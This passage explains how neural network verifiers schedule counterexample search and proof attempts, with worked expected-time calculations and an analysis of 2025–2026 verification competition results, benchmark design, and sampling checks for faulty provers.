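A useful report gives the verdict first and the statistical result second, with the distribution, the number of samples and the confidence level. For example: "Unknown. We found no violations in 1,000 independent uniform samples from X. With 95 per cent confidence, the violation rate under uniform sampling is at most 0.30 per cent." If an adaptive search also found nothing, the report should list its method and the number of restarts and steps separately, because those runs do not count towards the number of independent samples.

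## Ordering the search and the proof, and what each settles

A search can only show that a property is false, and an over-approximation is mainly useful for showing that it is true, so most tools run both. The order affects the running time and, under a deadline, can determine whether the tool reaches a verdict, but it doesn't change the verdict if both finish.

### Common schedules

The 2020 version of NNV tries to prove the property first and searches only if the proof is inconclusive. For the annual competition, its developers reversed the order. Brix and colleagues describe the competition schedule for 2024, and the tool's entries for 2025 and 2026 describe the same steps:

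1. Simulate a fixed number of inputs, and stop if one is a counterexample.
2. Try to prove the property with the relaxed star, the loosest and fastest of the star methods.
3. If that fails, use a tighter approximation.
4. If that fails too, run the exact analysis where the network is small enough, until it proves the property or time runs out.

The developers adapt this sequence to each benchmark, so the analysis of an easy network may start at a later step. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN also search first.

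Agate starts an adversarial attack and a proof attempt at the same time. The proof attempt uses interval arithmetic and repeatedly splits the input box. Agate's competition score is useless for judging this schedule because Agate produced invalid witnesses.

NeVer2, an open-source verifier in the 2024 competition, alternates between proof and search. It over-approximates the network's possible outputs and, if the result overlaps the forbidden outputs, checks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem at a ReLU that could be active or inactive and repeats both steps.

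### The ordering rule

Suppose a search takes s seconds and finds a counterexample with probability q, while a proof attempt takes v seconds and succeeds with probability r. Whichever method goes second runs only if the other fails, so the expected times are

search first: s + (1 − q)·v

proof first: v + (1 − r)·s.

Both contain s + v. Searching first saves q·v from that total, and proving first saves r·s. Searching first is therefore faster when q·v is greater than r·s, or equivalently when

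q/s > r/v.

Each side is a chance of success per second. Suppose a search takes 0.1 seconds and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and a proof attempt takes 5 seconds and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 3 for the search and 0.1 for the proof. Searching first takes 0.1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.6 seconds on average, and proving first takes 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05 seconds. Either order settles 80 per cent of the properties.

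The estimates can be rough. If the other numbers stay the same, searching first remains faster until the search takes 3 seconds or its chance of success drops to 1 per cent.

Running times often differ between true and false properties, so it matters which averages go into the rule. Searching first avoids proof attempts only on properties that the search falsifies, so v should be the average proof time on those. Similarly, s should be the average search time on properties that the proof would settle, where the search always uses its whole budget because there is nothing to find. Neither average should include work that both methods share, such as loading the network.

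In Tran and colleagues' results for ACAS Xu property 3, the approximate star took 52 seconds for 45 networks, or about 1.16 seconds each. It proved the property for 29, and three of the others violated it. Searching first would save about 3.5 seconds of proof attempts if it found all three violations, but it would add 29 searches on networks that the approximate star would have proved anyway. It therefore saves time overall if each search takes less than 0.12 seconds, which is ample time for 1,000 batched runs of such a small network.

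The same reasoning applies to a sequence of proof methods. Running the approximate star before the exact one took 52 seconds and would have saved about 200 seconds of exact analysis on the 29 networks it proved. Running the zonotope before the approximate star would have wasted a little time, because it took 3 seconds and would have saved only about 2.3 seconds on the two networks it proved.

Running the search and the proof at the same time changes little in the example that averaged 3.6 seconds. On separate processors, the average falls to 3.53 seconds. If both share one processor equally, it rises to 3.63 seconds because the search slows the proof down. But a parallel schedule has the advantage of needing no estimates. With equal shares, whichever method succeeds takes at most twice as long as it would alone.

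### Searching again after a failed proof

When a proof attempt fails, the property is more likely to be false than before, which can make a second search worthwhile. Suppose that out of 100 properties, an initial search falsifies 30, proof attempts then prove 50, and 10 of the remaining 20 are false. The share of undecided properties that are false rises from 14 per cent (10 of 70) after the search to 50 per cent (10 of 20) after the proof attempts.

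A failed proof is stronger evidence of a violation when the proof method can verify more of the safe networks. Three of the 45 ACAS Xu networks tested on property 3 violate it, or 6.7 per cent. Among the 43 that the zonotope method could not verify, the share was 7.0 per cent, so its failure was almost no evidence of a violation. Among the 16 that the approximate star method could not verify, the share was 19 per cent.

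A second search is most likely to succeed if it uses information the first one lacked, such as the worst point of the failed proof or a list of the boxes still unproved. Drawing more samples from the same distribution can also help, but the returns fall quickly. The table assumes that 3 in 16 properties are false, that violation rates of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 are equally likely among them, and that the computer runs the network a million times per second. Each row assumes that no earlier sample found a violation.

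| Samples | Chance of a hit | Time | Chance per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 1,000 | 8.1% | 0.001 s | 81 |
| next 99,000 | 9.7% | 0.099 s | 0.98 |
| next 900,000 | 2.1% | 0.9 s | 0.023 |

A five-second proof attempt that succeeds on half of the true properties scores about 0.1. The first 100,000 samples should therefore come before the proof attempt and the other 900,000 after it. If the proof fails, the chance of a hit in those 900,000 samples roughly doubles, to 4 per cent, which raises their score to 0.045. An exact analysis that takes ten minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores only 0.0015, so it should come after the samples.

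### Dividing the remaining time

Once the quick methods have failed, the user is left with a long search and a long refinement, usually without good estimates for either. Alternating between them is safer than picking one. Both can resume where they stopped, since a search only needs new samples and a splitting verifier can keep its list of unresolved sub-problems.

The search and the proof can get unequal shares of the time. If the search gets a tenth, a proof that needs an hour takes about 67 minutes, and a search that needs one minute takes ten. This split is a reasonable default after a first search has found no violations, because any that exist are probably rare. A larger share for the search makes sense when the proof has stalled, for example when the number of unresolved sub-problems keeps growing and the bounds barely improve.

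Alternating also lets each method use the other's results. Once the verifier proves a sub-problem, the search can skip that region. Samples with a large margin show which sub-problems are most likely to contain a counterexample, and a tool such as Oliva could use them to decide which to examine next.

### Violations and proofs in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition results show how much a simple search can achieve next to a simple proof. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline for the competition. It runs PGD and then a linear relaxation without splitting, adjusting the slopes of the relaxation if the first bounds are too loose. It ran on a machine without a GPU.

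Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the competition's main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 properties. The table includes n2v, a new Python tool from the group behind NNV.

| Tool | Benchmarks | Violated | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| n2v | 21 | 1,045 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 1,007 | 544 |
| NNV | 19 | 963 | 1,028 |

The totals are not directly comparable because the tools took part in different benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple and NNV all have results on 14 of them. On those 14, α,β-CROWN found 1,042 violations, SuperSimple 1,007 and NNV 910. α,β-CROWN proved 1,527 properties, NNV 883 and SuperSimple 525. SuperSimple, the basic tool, found 97 per cent as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 34 per cent as many properties.

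One benchmark accounts for much of this. SuperSimple found 662 of its violations on safeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers. Without safeNLP its shares are 91 per cent of the violations and 33 per cent of the proofs, so the contrast remains. (Both percentages compare it with α,β-CROWN. Some properties that no tool falsified may also be false.)

The results for individual benchmarks also show where each kind of search works. NNV's entry describes its search as simulation-guided, while n2v and SuperSimple use PGD.

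| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | n2v | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 38 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 50 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 644 | 645 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 29 | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 10 |

NNV did at least as well as n2v on the benchmarks with few inputs, and found nine more violations on ACAS Xu. On the two sets of colour images, n2v found 67 violations and NNV found 22. This fits the advantage of gradient steps over random changes on images. The comparison is imperfect because the tools also use different proof methods, and NNV's exact analysis can find violations that its simulations missed.

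These counts also give rough values for the ordering rule. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple falsified 29 properties and proved 120, so searching first saves time only if a search takes less than about a quarter as long as a proof attempt. On safeNLP it falsified 662 and proved 161, so searching first is faster even if a search takes four times as long. On the database and video-streaming networks, all 194 properties are true, so any search is wasted time. A user with many similar properties can run both methods on the first 50 or so and use the results to choose the order for the rest.

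### Why NNV found more violations in 2026

The number of violations credited to NNV rose from 354 in 2025 to 963 in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues give the 2025 results for each benchmark, so readers can see where the increase came from.

| Benchmark | NNV 2025 | NNV 2026 | Most by any tool, 2025 | Most by any tool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 176 | 645 | 647 | 662 |
| CORA image classifiers | 57 | 104 | 131 | 127 |
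| SAT ReLU | 16 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Malware classifiers | 4 | 17 | 19 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0 | 12 | 29 | 33 |

Wider participation explains very little of the increase. Of the 609 additional violations, 469 came from safeNLP and only 21 from benchmarks new to the main track. The number of violations to find did not grow much either, since the highest count on safeNLP rose by only 15.

The counterexample format is also an unlikely cause. The competition records an incorrect result when a tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Under the exact rule, NNV had no incorrect results in 2025, so it cannot have reported hundreds of violations with faulty files. It earned no points on about two thirds of the safeNLP properties. The looser tolerance of 2026 might have added a few borderline cases, but raising the tolerance from zero to 10⁻⁶ left NNV's 2025 count at 354.

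That leaves a change in the tool. Its developers describe the search in the same words in both years, as simulation for a fixed number of samples, but do not give the number. A larger budget, a different way of drawing the inputs or faster code could each explain the difference. Faster code seems plausible because NNV's proofs also increased on several benchmarks, from 71 to 130 on ACAS Xu and from 172 to 254 on safeNLP, which allows only 20 seconds per property. However, its proofs on the CORA image classifiers fell from 19 to zero, which a general speedup would not explain. Both competition versions of the code are public, and comparing them could show what changed.

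The 2025 version left 732 safeNLP properties undecided. α,β-CROWN found violations of 471 of them, so at least 64 per cent were false. A user who had taken these "unknown" verdicts as weak evidence of safety would usually have been wrong.

### How benchmark designers choose the properties

Competition results reflect the choice of properties as well as the quality of the tools. Designers often remove properties that are too easy, and they define "easy" in terms of particular methods.

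The vision-transformer benchmark excludes images that PGD could falsify and images that a basic linear relaxation could prove, so the lack of violations there does not mean that searching vision transformers is pointless. If PGD can falsify 290 of 1,000 properties, removing those 290 lowers its success rate on the benchmark from 29 per cent to zero without any change to the networks or the search.

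The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks went through only half of this process. Their designers removed the properties that the standard relaxation could prove, but kept a share of about 18 per cent with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools. SuperSimple, which relies on the same kind of relaxation, found 68 violations on these two benchmarks and proved no properties. It would probably prove more on unfiltered images.

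In a benchmark on electricity networks, the size of the input changes and the threshold of each property were adjusted until a simple PGD search no longer found counterexamples easily. SuperSimple found none, α,β-CROWN found six, and NNV and SobolBox, which do not depend on PGD, found three each. A benchmark that is hard for one kind of search may be easier for another. The same caution applies to SoundnessBench, whose planted counterexamples are designed to be hard for PGD to find.

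The way benchmark properties are chosen can also favour the search. In a benchmark of networks with two inputs, the designer sampled outputs from each network so that a random threshold would be about as likely to fall inside the network's output range as outside it, and chose the direction of the inequality at random. A threshold inside the range always gives a false property. A threshold outside it gives one half the time, and any single sample then refutes the property. The scheme therefore favours false properties, although only 12 of the 32 properties in 2026 were false. NNV, n2v and SobolBox each found all 12 violations.

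The ReluSplitter benchmark separates the difficulty of searching from the difficulty of proving. It mixes original networks with networks rewritten to compute the same function using more ReLUs that can take either mode. The rewriting loosens over-approximations but, apart from rounding, does not change the outputs that a search checks. On this benchmark, SuperSimple found all 24 known violations but only 28 of the 96 proofs that α,β-CROWN found. When a network's structure is awkward for a verifier but its function is ordinary, it makes sense to give the search more of the time.

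### Using samples to test the prover

Samples that find no counterexample can still expose a faulty proof, because any real output outside the computed bounds shows that the bounds are wrong. ACT has this check built in.

The comparison works better if it covers the values inside the network as well as the final output. In the two-input example, the correct upper line for each ReLU on the full square is s/2 + 1. Suppose a bug makes the program use s/2 + 1/2, which is valid only when s lies between −1 and 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 1, so the program reports an upper bound of 2. This happens to be the network's true maximum, so no sampled output will exceed it, and checking only the output will never reveal the bug.

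A check at each ReLU finds the bug almost immediately. At the input (0.9, 0.6), the sum is 1.5 and the ReLU returns 1.5, but the faulty line allows at most 1.25. The line fails whenever the sum or the difference is greater than 1 or less than −1. This happens for half of all uniform samples, so ten samples expose the bug 99.9 per cent of the time. On another network, the same bug could produce a false proof.

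The success formula applies here too, with p as the probability that a sample falls outside one of the bounds. The check usually catches bounds that are badly wrong but often misses those that exclude only rare values. It needs a small allowance for rounding, because a value computed in float32 can land just outside a bound that is correct for real numbers. If the verifier has split the problem, the program must compare each sample with the bounds for the sub-problem that contains it.

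A verifier can compute every bound correctly and still produce a false proof, for example by skipping a sub-problem or combining the results of its sub-problems wrongly. Comparing values with bounds cannot reveal such a bug, but a counterexample to the supposedly proved property can. A few thousand samples are therefore worth drawing even after a successful proof, especially when the code is new. One such new tool is Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 and was built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It had no incorrect results in the main track, but the competition detects a false proof only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

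ACT had ten incorrect results in 2026, seven of them on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits. It proved all 64 true properties there but gave a correct result for only one of the eight false ones. The published counts do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, and ACT's developers do not state whether the consistency check was active during the competition. If the seven errors were false proofs, running SuperSimple's PGD search alongside ACT would have exposed them, because that search found valid counterexamples to all eight false properties.
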